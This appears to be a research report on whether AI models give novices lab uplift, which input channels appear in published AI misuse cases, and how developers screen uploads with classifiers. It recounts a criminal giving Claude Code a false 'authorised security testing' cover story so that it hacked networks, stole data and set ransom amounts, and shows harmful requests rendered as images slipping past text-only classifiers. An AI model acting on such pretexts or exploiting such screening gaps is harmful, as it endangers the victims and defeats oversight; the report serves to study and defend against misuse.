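The five tasks used low-risk materials but resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal and an equipped laboratory, but no written procedure and no technical help from staff. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

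| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group completed all the core tasks, compared with four in the model group. This difference is too small to be much evidence that either group had the advantage. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

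Cell culture came closest to a statistically significant result. If models made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would appear about 6 percent of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, success rates were 79.7 percent with models and 62.5 percent without, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is less reliable, though, because it excludes people who dropped out, some of whom may have left because their work was going badly.

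Few people completed the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of people would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 percent would succeed with both the internet and AI models, with a plausible range of 15 to 52 percent.

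The model group also got further on tasks it didn't finish. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached the step.

The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks. Success rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

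However, a very large effect is unlikely, at least for models from mid-2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The upper end of the original trial's interval is about half that uplift.

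### Did uploading photographs help?

Everyone in the model group could upload images, and about 60 percent did. Hong and colleagues checked whether people who uploaded more images were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratio was 0.95 (95 percent confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52), where 1 would mean no relationship.

This ratio compares people whose numbers of uploads differ by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation among participants. For someone with the group's average success rate of 69 percent, uploading that many more images would be associated with a rate of about 68 percent, but the interval runs from 57 to 77 percent. A rise to 77 percent would be more than half the gap between the model group and the internet group in cell culture, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect.

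The participants also chose whether to upload photos, and people who are struggling may send more of them. In an invented example, 40 confident participants would each have an 80 percent chance of success without photos, 40 struggling ones would each have a 40 percent chance, and uploading photos would add 10 percentage points to anyone's chance. If 10 confident and 30 struggling participants upload, on average 24 of the 40 uploaders will succeed, compared with 28 of the 40 others. Photos would then seem harmful even though they improved every uploader's chance. The bias could also run the other way, since careful people may both take more photos and do better work.

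The count of uploads also had gaps. It covered only OpenAI's and Google's models because Claude's records did not include exported files, so a participant who sent every photo to Claude would have counted as never uploading one. Claude accounted for about a quarter of the tokens the group generated. The count also covered images for all five tasks, although a picture that helped someone assemble DNA would not have helped with their cell culture.

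One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, suspects that more data will be needed to find out whether image uploads help.

The trial's overall result is a better, though indirect, clue. The model group could upload images, and it still probably gained less than 2.6-fold on a typical task. Unless the models' written advice made their results worse, the same limit applies to the average gain from photos as these beginners used them. But we can infer little from this about how much photos could help people who used them often and well.

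Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which supports the idea that beginners need to see laboratory work. The ratings are not evidence that uploading photos would help, because an uploaded photo shows the model what the beginner has done, whereas a video shows the beginner what correct work looks like.

### Bad advice that a camera would not have corrected

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went through the participants' chats with the models and their laboratory notebooks to examine why success rates were low. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the beginners' lack of skill may not fully explain the results.

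The clearest example comes from the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right components from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the model group requested the right components but only 12 completed the task, so 44 people seemed to have failed in the laboratory.

Many of those 56 had requested wrong components as well as the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right components and a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

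Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, and a model given photos of their work might have helped some of them. Photos of the bench would have done little for people who had chosen the wrong components beforehand.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift even if nobody uploaded an image, so comparing the new result with the old one would not show what photos had added.

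### The Los Alamos pilot

The closest thing to a test of live video happened during preparations for a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that accepted video, speech and text. The researchers thought untrained people might do better with spoken and visual guidance than with writing.

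Volunteers generally found this version distracting and went back to written instructions. Some disliked the voice or the frequent interruptions, and some had trouble positioning the camera to show their work. The model also often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none, a mistake the camera should have helped to prevent.

For the study itself, the researchers switched to ChatGPT o1, which participants used by typing, and the red-button problem seemed to disappear. But the switch changed both the model and the input channel, so the problem may have occurred because the earlier model was weaker, not because it used video. The researchers also did not count how often each problem occurred.

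The study had ten participants, all employees of the laboratory with no experience of this kind of work. Five used o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. Their three-day task was to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three people in the o1 group and one in the internet group completed all three days on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four and three. A chemical analysis then confirmed the product for three people in the o1 group and two in the internet group.

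If o1 made no difference, the o1 group would still have a first-attempt lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the results harder to interpret. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of uplift from text, and it did not test photos.

Despite the trouble with video, Romero-Severson and colleagues believe that the laboratory assistants most useful to people with little skill will probably need vision, video and voice. They suggest that the interfaces they used were not good enough yet.

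### Goggles that guide laboratory work

Some researchers are building such assistants into goggles. A camera films what the wearer sees, a model compares the work with the intended procedure, and the display can show the next step or warn of a mistake. Wearers can get help without having to notice a problem, take a photo and think of a question. That could matter a great deal, since many participants in the Active Site trial apparently never uploaded an image.

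Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which adds computer images to the wearer's view, might teach hands-on skills better than text. They cite LabOS, a system that watches scientists at work and assists them. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes another system, APEX, which combines AI with mixed-reality goggles. Two of APEX's developers carried out all the experiments. A trial with beginners from outside the project would be a harder test of whether the goggles can replace a human teacher.

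Goggles also change several things at once. They give the model a continuous view, free the wearer's hands and show guidance at the moment it's needed. If people did better with goggles than with a chat window, the improvement might come from the display instead of the camera. To separate the two, researchers could give some participants the same goggles with the camera's feed to the model switched off.

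### A trial with text, photographs and live video

To find out what image input adds, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to different input channels. Everyone would have internet access and use the same model version. One group would only type, a second could also upload photos, and a third could do both and share live video from a head-mounted camera. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of photo uploads, and comparing the last two would show what continuous viewing adds.

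All participants should take photos at fixed points in the work, including the text group, whose photos the software would not send to the model. Otherwise, the photo group might do better simply because taking a picture made people stop and look. Fixed points would also ensure that everyone in the photo group sent photos to the model. The video group would need to practice with the camera beforehand to avoid repeating the trouble at Los Alamos.

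The tasks would have to be harmless, as they were in both earlier studies. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into separate parts, so that people who fail at one can still attempt the next. In the Active Site trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus. The virus task therefore compared only people who had succeeded at cell culture, and the models may have affected who did.

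Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the very low success rates in its core sequence made differences harder to detect than rates near one half would have.

Even so, the trial would need many more people than the earlier ones. By the statistical standards Hong and colleagues planned for, detecting a rise from 55 to 69 percent, about the size of the gap in cell culture, would take roughly 200 people in each group. But photos would probably account for only part of a model's benefit, and detecting a rise half that size, from 62 to 69 percent, would take nearly 800 people in each group, or about 2,400 in all.

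The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. Most of that was fixed cost, according to METR, so a larger trial would cost less per person but still be expensive. It would be cheaper to record how many steps each person completed and how many errors they made, which yields more information per participant than a pass or fail. Researchers could also start with the comparison of pictures and written descriptions, which needs no laboratory, and run the full trial only if pictures made a clear difference.

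The results would become outdated quickly, since four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR's article proposes running such trials about twice a year. Each repeat should keep a text-only group using the newest model. Without one, researchers could mistake an improvement in the model's written advice for an effect of photos or video.

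## Which input channels appear in recorded misuse

The best evidence of which inputs offenders have used comes from the misuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish after banning accounts. These reports describe fraud, hacking and influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion, often through fake social media accounts). Laboratory trials instead measure how much a new kind of input could help someone.

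### A count of 26 cases

The count below covers 26 cases from four reports: Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). These cases are only part of what the companies have published.

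The coding rule looks at what the offender put into the model, not at what the model produced:

- One entry in a report is one case, even if it covers several groups.
- Pasted text counts as typed text.
- Files, images and speech count only if the report describes the offender supplying them.
- Any use of a coding agent or connected tool counts as tool use.
- The channel is "not given" if a report describes the model's work but not how the material reached it.

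| Channel | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed or pasted text only | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Uploaded files | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Images | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Voice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools and coding agents | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Not given | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Account banned before any input | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows add up to 27 because one OpenAI case involved both a file and images.

Of the 26 cases, 13 involved only text. All 13 come from OpenAI, and all four tool cases come from Anthropic, which probably reflects what each company reports more than how offenders behave. OpenAI usually describes the prompts people gave ChatGPT, while Anthropic's report concentrates on its coding agent. In four other cases, Anthropic's report doesn't make clear which channel the offender used. Those cases could raise the total for text to as many as 17, or the total for tools to as many as eight.

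Some of the text cases are also judgement calls. One romance scammer "shared" a letter with ChatGPT, which could mean pasting or uploading it. A user apparently linked to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT for daily breaking news, which probably required a web search, but OpenAI does not mention one.

The count excludes OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under invented names. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, says they also made fake leaked documents,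 but that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the Russian operation's impact at 5 on a six-point scale, its highest rating so far. The operators could have produced the internal reports with typed prompts alone, and the local employees' research did not depend on ChatGPT.

Google's reports are not in the count either, but they include a kind of misuse that doesn't fit the table well. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) describes malware that requests code from Gemini while the malware is running. The input is text, but a program sends it, so removing image or voice input from a chat app would not affect such an attack.

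### Extortion and espionage

The extortion case reported by Anthropic is the clearest example of a newer input channel contributing to misuse. One criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal gave it a file of standing instructions with a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped break into networks and collected passwords. It then sorted the stolen records and set ransom amounts based on the victims' finances. In the ransom notes, the criminal threatened to publish the data and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

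Typed text would have been enough for the ransom notes and technical advice. But the criminal would have had to run every command by hand and paste back the results, for one organisation after another. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team as saying one person could now do what might otherwise have taken a team. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many organisations the same criminal could have attacked with a text-only model.

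The espionage case is less clear. A Chinese attacker used Claude against targets in Vietnam for nine months, and appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural systems. Claude helped with 12 of the 14 types of activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. Anthropic describes Claude's role as adviser, programmer and analyst, but doesn't say that Claude ran anything itself. A text-only model could have done most of this work, although the attacker would have had to copy and paste more.

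In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal on a Russian-language forum used MCP, the standard for connecting models to outside services, to have Claude analyse stealer logs. Password-stealing malware collects these records from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited and built profiles of the victims. The connection mattered mainly because it let the criminal process logs in bulk, since anyone could paste a single log into a chat window.

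### Romance scams

Anthropic also found a Telegram bot that sold AI help to romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with a "high EQ" (emotional intelligence). Claude wrote the messages, while other models generated pictures for fake profiles.

Anthropic calls the service multimodal, but its report describes only image generation, so the table lists photo uploads as not given. Scammers could have produced the messages with typed text alone, by pasting in what a victim wrote and asking for a reply. An uploaded photo of the victim might have produced a more specific compliment, but the scammer could also have described the photo in words.

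OpenAI gives a fuller account of a similar scam, which it calls "Date Bait". Advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them to Telegram. There, scammers used ChatGPT to translate and write messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "missions". They also used it to create a logo and a portrait of a fake receptionist. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

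Nothing in OpenAI's account of Date Bait required image upload. Image generation was useful, but the scammers could instead have taken a portrait from someone's social media page, as other scammers in the same report apparently did.

### Screenshots, résumés and an uploaded work report

In the three image cases, the images mostly saved users time. One case involved accounts, probably in China, used to write emails inviting American officials and analysts to do paid consulting, a common way for intelligence services to approach potential recruits. A user uploaded screenshots of one person's LinkedIn profile and asked ChatGPT to tailor an email to that person's background. Copying the text from the profile would have worked as well and taken perhaps a minute longer.

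A user in the same group, who claimed to be a novice programmer, uploaded another screenshot, showing the computer's hardware specifications, to get help installing face-swapping software. The screenshot could have spared the user several questions, but the specifications were already on the screen as text, and the installation instructions were public. OpenAI found no evidence that any of the targets replied to the emails.

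In the other two image cases, people running influence campaigns had ChatGPT edit pictures for social media. One group added text to generic images of the electricity market to blame data centres for rising bills. Ordinary editing software could have done this in a few minutes.

That group also uploaded a work report on its methods, including how to set up accounts that social networks would not detect. OpenAI learned a great deal from the upload about the campaign's aims and strategy. Users who submit whole documents instead of short requests give a company's investigators more evidence.

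In both file cases, the users could have done the same work with pasted text. In Anthropic's case, North Korean workers used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. One reconstructed prompt refers to an attached PDF about a job, and another refers to an image that the user would send. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which applicants uploaded résumés and asked ChatGPT to answer interview questions based on them. Having the résumé in the conversation helps keep the answers consistent with an invented career, but a résumé is short enough to paste.

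### An influence campaign that needed only text

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a network, possibly part of a Chinese influence operation, that used ChatGPT to write batches of social media posts. The network used the posts to attack the president of the Philippines, accuse Vietnam of damaging the South China Sea and insult Hong Kong democracy activists. Most posts received little or no response, and often the only replies came from the network's other accounts.

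Typed text was enough for this campaign, which may not have needed ChatGPT at all. Part of the network kept posting after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

In another campaign, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six posts are too few to prove much, but since they all came from the same prompt, the size of each account's audience probably affected views far more than how the text was made. If so, letting the user upload images or speak would have done little to increase the campaign's reach.

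Refusals have limited effect for a similar reason. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

### Why the count can't show how common each channel is

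The companies choose which cases to publish. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks in under two years, and Anthropic describes its cases as "several recent examples". Other companies can learn more from a new type of attack through a coding agent than from another batch of pasted scam messages, so the new attack is more likely to appear in a report. This would make misuse through tools look more common, relative to misuse through text, than it is.

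Each company also sees only what happens on its own service. According to the Chinese user's status reports, colleagues had tried DeepSeek and Qwen, which are open-weight models, and YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images. People can run all three on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them. The count also leaves out the many sexualised pictures Grok produced, because they were made on another company's service.

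Text may also be easier to trace. In several influence cases, OpenAI's investigators searched the web for text ChatGPT had produced and found it posted on social media. A private phone call leaves no similar public record to search. The zero for voice is therefore weak evidence that people don't misuse spoken input. Much voice fraud would not appear in these reports anyway, because cloned voices come mainly from separate services.

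Some misuse looks harmless whichever input channel it comes through. OpenAI says many of the requests it investigated, such as translating a message or modifying code, could have been innocent or abusive depending on context. It often had to rely on patterns across many conversations to tell the difference.

The published cases are probably a tiny share of the total. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as they used it to commit them. If "millions" means at least two million, people used it to commit scams at least about 670,000 times a month. The estimate is rough and OpenAI did not break it down by input channel, but it shows that we can learn little about typical misuse from a few dozen published cases.

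### The figures a developer would have to publish

Three figures for each channel would allow a comparison: the number of uses, the number of confirmed violations, and the share of all violations that the company detects. The estimated rate would then be:

violations per use = confirmed violations ÷ (detection rate × number of uses)

The table uses invented figures to show why all three are necessary.

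| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Confirmed violations | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 10% |
| Estimated violations | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Estimated violations per million uses | 20 | 100 |

Text had ten times as many confirmed violations as images, but both channels had 10 confirmed violations per million uses. After correcting for detection, the rate for images is five times as high as the rate for text.

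Detection rates are the hardest of these figures to obtain, because a company doesn't know what it has missed. It could send its own test violations through each channel and record how many its systems flag, but this would cover only the kinds of misuse its testers thought of. It could also have people review a random sample of conversations. At 20 violations per million uses, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about two, so the company would have to read a very large number of private conversations to get a reliable estimate.

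Every channel would also need the same definition of a use. One request to a coding agent can set off hundreds of actions, while a typed conversation may contain dozens of short requests. Agents would look much safer if a company counted each action as a use than if it counted each whole task.

Even accurate rates would not show how much risk a channel adds. A company could measure that by opening a new channel to randomly chosen accounts first and comparing their total violations, across all channels, with those of accounts still waiting for access.

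## How uploads are screened for harmful content

How much misuse a company detects depends on the checks it runs between receiving an upload and returning an answer. One check is the model's own refusal. Most of the others are moderation classifiers, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as harmful so that software can block them. Photographs, voice recordings and long documents go through different checks, and OpenAI has publicly described many of the ones it uses.

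### Known abuse images

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as soon as a developer's program submits them. The simplest kind of scan looks for known abuse images. Software converts each submitted image to a perceptual hash, a short code that summarises its appearance, and compares it with a list of hashes from those known images.

A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to 64 grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. If the hashes of two pictures differ in only a few squares, the software treats the pictures as the same. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, explains that this method can recognise a picture even after someone has resized or compressed it. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* says that Anthropic computes such a hash for every image users send to its own services and checks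 it against a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of abuse in the United States.

Hash matching can't find new abuse images, so companies add a classifier trained to recognise them. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 84 percent came from hash matching and 13 percent from such a classifier. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 reports for the same period. These totals don't show which service has more abuse, because they also depend on the number of users and the quality of detection. OpenAI notes that several reports can concern the same user or picture.

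Image upload has led to at least one new kind of misuse. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload abuse images and ask for detailed written descriptions of them. OpenAI uses hash matching and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to block these requests. These safeguards are hard to test because US law forbids companies from testing their models with this material, even if it is simulated.

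Hash matching would have done little in the Grok case, because ordinary photographs of clothed people are on no list of abuse images.

### Text from pictures and speech

If the photograph matches nothing, the system can check any writing in it. For GPT-4V in 2023, OpenAI used optical character recognition, which turns pictured letters into text, and then calculated moderation scores for that text. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI transcribed both the user's speech and the model's spoken reply. It ran its existing text classifier on both transcripts and blocked the reply if the classifier found certain kinds of serious harm.

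Converting uploads to text lets a developer reuse a text classifier that already works well, but the conversion loses information. A photograph without writing produces no text. A transcript of "you'll be sorry you did that" is the same whether the speaker is joking or making a threat. Transcripts also leave out music and the sound of a voice, so OpenAI needed separate filters for music and for imitated voices.

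Text and an image can each be harmless alone but harmful together. For example, a pupil might upload a photo of a classmate crying and type "Write something funny I can send her about this." Together, the photo and the text are a request for help with bullying. OpenAI identified such combinations as a new risk when it released GPT-4V, and trained the model to refuse them.

A text classifier cannot screen images unless it is given text extracted from them. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests through three classifiers, first as typed text and then as images of the same words. Two text-only classifiers blocked 100 and 81 of the typed requests and none of the images. A multimodal classifier, which receives the image as well as the text, blocked 99 of the requests in each form.

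The 300-page report is easier to convert, since the system extracts its text anyway, but its length causes trouble. Suppose a classifier scores each page separately and wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless report sets off at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.26, or 26 percent

Scoring the whole report at once would avoid this, but the classifier might then miss a single harmful paragraph.

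### Classifiers that work on images and sound directly

Many multimodal classifiers are small language models that accept several kinds of input. They label the input "safe" or "unsafe", usually with a category of harm. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes one that also explains its decision in writing. In *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained another to reason before it decides, using 181,000 examples of text, images, video and sound.

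*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight dedicated classifiers with seven general models asked to act as moderators. The table shows results for four of the 15 and the average for all 15. "Harmful combinations" are pairs of texts and images that are harmless separately but harmful together. In the last column, the images and requests are harmless, but the wording resembles known jailbreaks.

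| Model | Harmful spoken requests detected | Harmful combinations detected | False alarms, ordinary image questions | False alarms, suspicious wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99% | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 99% | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 91% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Average of all 15 | 91% | 39% | 17% | 46% |

GuardReasoner-Omni-7B detected the largest number of harmful combinations, but it would have blocked one in five ordinary questions about images. OmniGuard-7B rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the harmful combinations. The two general models in the table did better overall than either, though they are much larger and so cost more to run.

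Video was harder still. On harmful videos without accompanying text, the average detection rate was 42 percent, and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B managed only 8 percent.

A model can also achieve a high detection rate by flagging almost everything. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of image queries with blanks, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, still flagged 99 percent of them as unsafe.

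OpenAI offers developers a free classifier, omni-moderation, that accepts text and images but not sound. According to OpenAI, its category for advice on illegal acts covers only text, so an image sent alone always scores zero in that category. To catch a photographed request for such advice, a developer has to extract the words from the image first. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy for text only, from tests run in 2024. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 for sexual content and 0.75 for advice on illegal acts.

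Other developers publish classifiers that anyone can run. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares multimodal classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5. Their release doesn't show that either company uses them in its own chat products. *ProGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard models became notably less accurate when the input included an image.

### Refusals and checks on the answer

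An upload that passes these checks reaches the chat model, which may still refuse, so the total number of refusals can make a useless classifier look effective. When Zhang and colleagues put the harmful words in images, a text-only classifier blocked nothing, but the open model InternVL3-8B still refused 91 requests in 100. With the multimodal classifier, there were 100 refusals, 99 of them from the classifier.

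The difference was obvious with Pixtral 12B, which refuses less often. Without a classifier, 60 percent of the image requests produced a harmful answer. The two text-only classifiers barely changed that figure (59 and 61 percent), while the multimodal one cut it to 2 percent.

The last check examines the model's answer. This matters most when the model edits pictures, because an innocent-looking photo and a vague request can still produce a sexual image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the sequence of checks for such requests. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies. If the request passes, a multimodal "safety reasoning model" examines all the text and images that go into the image generator, then the finished picture before the user sees it.

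OpenAI tested this system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the main version of the model, 77.0 percent of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.1 percent produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The safeguards therefore stopped about 95 percent of the unsafe results. They stopped more than 99 percent in the sexual category but only about 78 percent in the category for crime and other wrongdoing. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the same safeguards block harmless edits.

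Checks on written answers also raise false alarms. OpenAI warns that its classifier can flag even a refusal if it discusses the harmful subject, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than block automatically.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives a million uploads a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier detects 95 percent of harmful uploads but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Each day it will catch 95 harmful uploads and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the uploads it flags will be harmful.

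In general, if p is the share of uploads that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are right = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

A test with many violations hides this problem, as with OpenAI's check for imitated voices. In Omni-UBench, where about 78 percent of the samples are unsafe, 99.7 percent of the example classifier's alarms would be correct.

A second check on the flagged uploads helps a great deal. Suppose a slower, more careful model confirms 90 percent of the harmful uploads that reach it and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the harmless ones.

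| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uploads | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 86 | 200 | 30% |

If a human reviewer needs a minute for each alarm, the first check alone would create 168 hours of work a day. Adding the second check would cut that to less than five hours. However, with both checks, the service misses 14 harmful uploads instead of five.

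The 2 percent figure is probably too low. Harmless uploads that the first model wrongly flagged are likely to be unusually hard to classify, so the second may make many of the same mistakes. If it wrongly confirmed 20 percent of them, only about 4 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

The company's response to an alarm should depend on these figures. If the alarm is false, asking the user to rephrase a request does little harm, but banning the account could do a lot. Anthropic received about 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and reversed about 42,000 bans. Those bans were for all kinds of violations, not just harmful uploads, and some wrongly banned users may never have appealed.

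### Cost and delay

Screening also costs less when a fast model checks every upload and a more careful model checks only those the first one flags. If the careful model costs 50 times as much per upload, running both on everything would cost 51 times as much as running the fast model alone. If the fast model flags 1 percent of uploads, running the careful model only on those would add about half to the cost of the fast model alone. At Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*, an event for developers of child-safety tools, participants explored this kind of combination for text, using OpenAI's fast moderation service with gpt-oss-safeguard, a slower model that applies a written policy.

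Screening delays are harder to avoid when the answer appears word by word. OpenAI returns moderation scores for such an answer only after the model has finished it, so a developer must either hold back the entire answer or let the user read it before the check is complete.

Spoken conversation leaves even less time for screening. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o replied to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as a person. Waiting to check a transcript of each complete reply would make the conversation halting. A check that runs while the model is talking, like the one for imitated voices, avoids this delay, but the listener may hear a few words before the check stops the reply.

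### Inspecting private files

People upload medical letters, contracts and family photographs, and a company can't screen these without processing their contents. Automatic screening reveals little if the system then deletes the file. The conflict with privacy becomes serious when a company keeps files or lets its staff look at them. In the example above, nearly all the files that staff would see after the first check are harmless. One might be a photo of a child's rash that a parent sent for medical advice.

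OpenAI says its child-safety experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it. For developers who use its models through a programming interface, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may include prompts and answers. Approved customers can have zero data retention, where OpenAI keeps neither after processing a request. Even for these customers, OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child abuse for human review, because the law requires it to report apparent abuse material.

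Deleting everything else limits what a company can detect. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and remote access in another. Neither request looks alarming by itself. Anthropic responded by requiring business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. It acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

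*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach, called Private Safety Processing. The customer's data stays on computers the customer controls, or is stored on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff can't see the content, even when the systems flag it.

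This protects privacy, but it also prevents OpenAI's staff from recognising a false alarm unless the customer shares the content. The arrangement suits a bank that wants to find out whether an employee is misusing the model, but is less suited to cases where the customer is the attacker. If OpenAI needs to investigate a severe risk, it reserves the right to keep and review flagged content from particular customers after notifying them in writing.

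Private Safety Processing is for businesses and developers. Axios reports that zero data retention does not cover free or personal paid ChatGPT plans, whose data settings stay the same.

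## How developers decide which inputs to open, and to whom

Before a developer can screen uploads, it has to decide whether to accept them, from whom and for what purposes. The rules it adopts are called access limits. OpenAI described one such decision in detail in 2023, while preparing to let the public send pictures to GPT-4.

### GPT-4V's six months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and gave the first outside users access in March 2023. These users included nearly 200 blind and low-vision people, who used it through Be My Eyes to get descriptions of photos from their phones. By September, this test group had grown to 16,000 people requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

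These testers mostly reported errors rather than misuse. One said the model had confidently described a menu item that did not exist. Such errors became rarer during the pilot but did not disappear. Be My Eyes therefore let users switch to a human volunteer and warned them not to rely on the model to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street.

Over a thousand people also tried GPT-4V in a three-month test for developers. OpenAI analysed a sample of their requests from July and August, looking for attempts to identify people, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. In a fifth of the sample, users asked for a general description or explanation of an image, with questions such as "where" or "who is this?" Users also asked for diagnoses and treatment advice.

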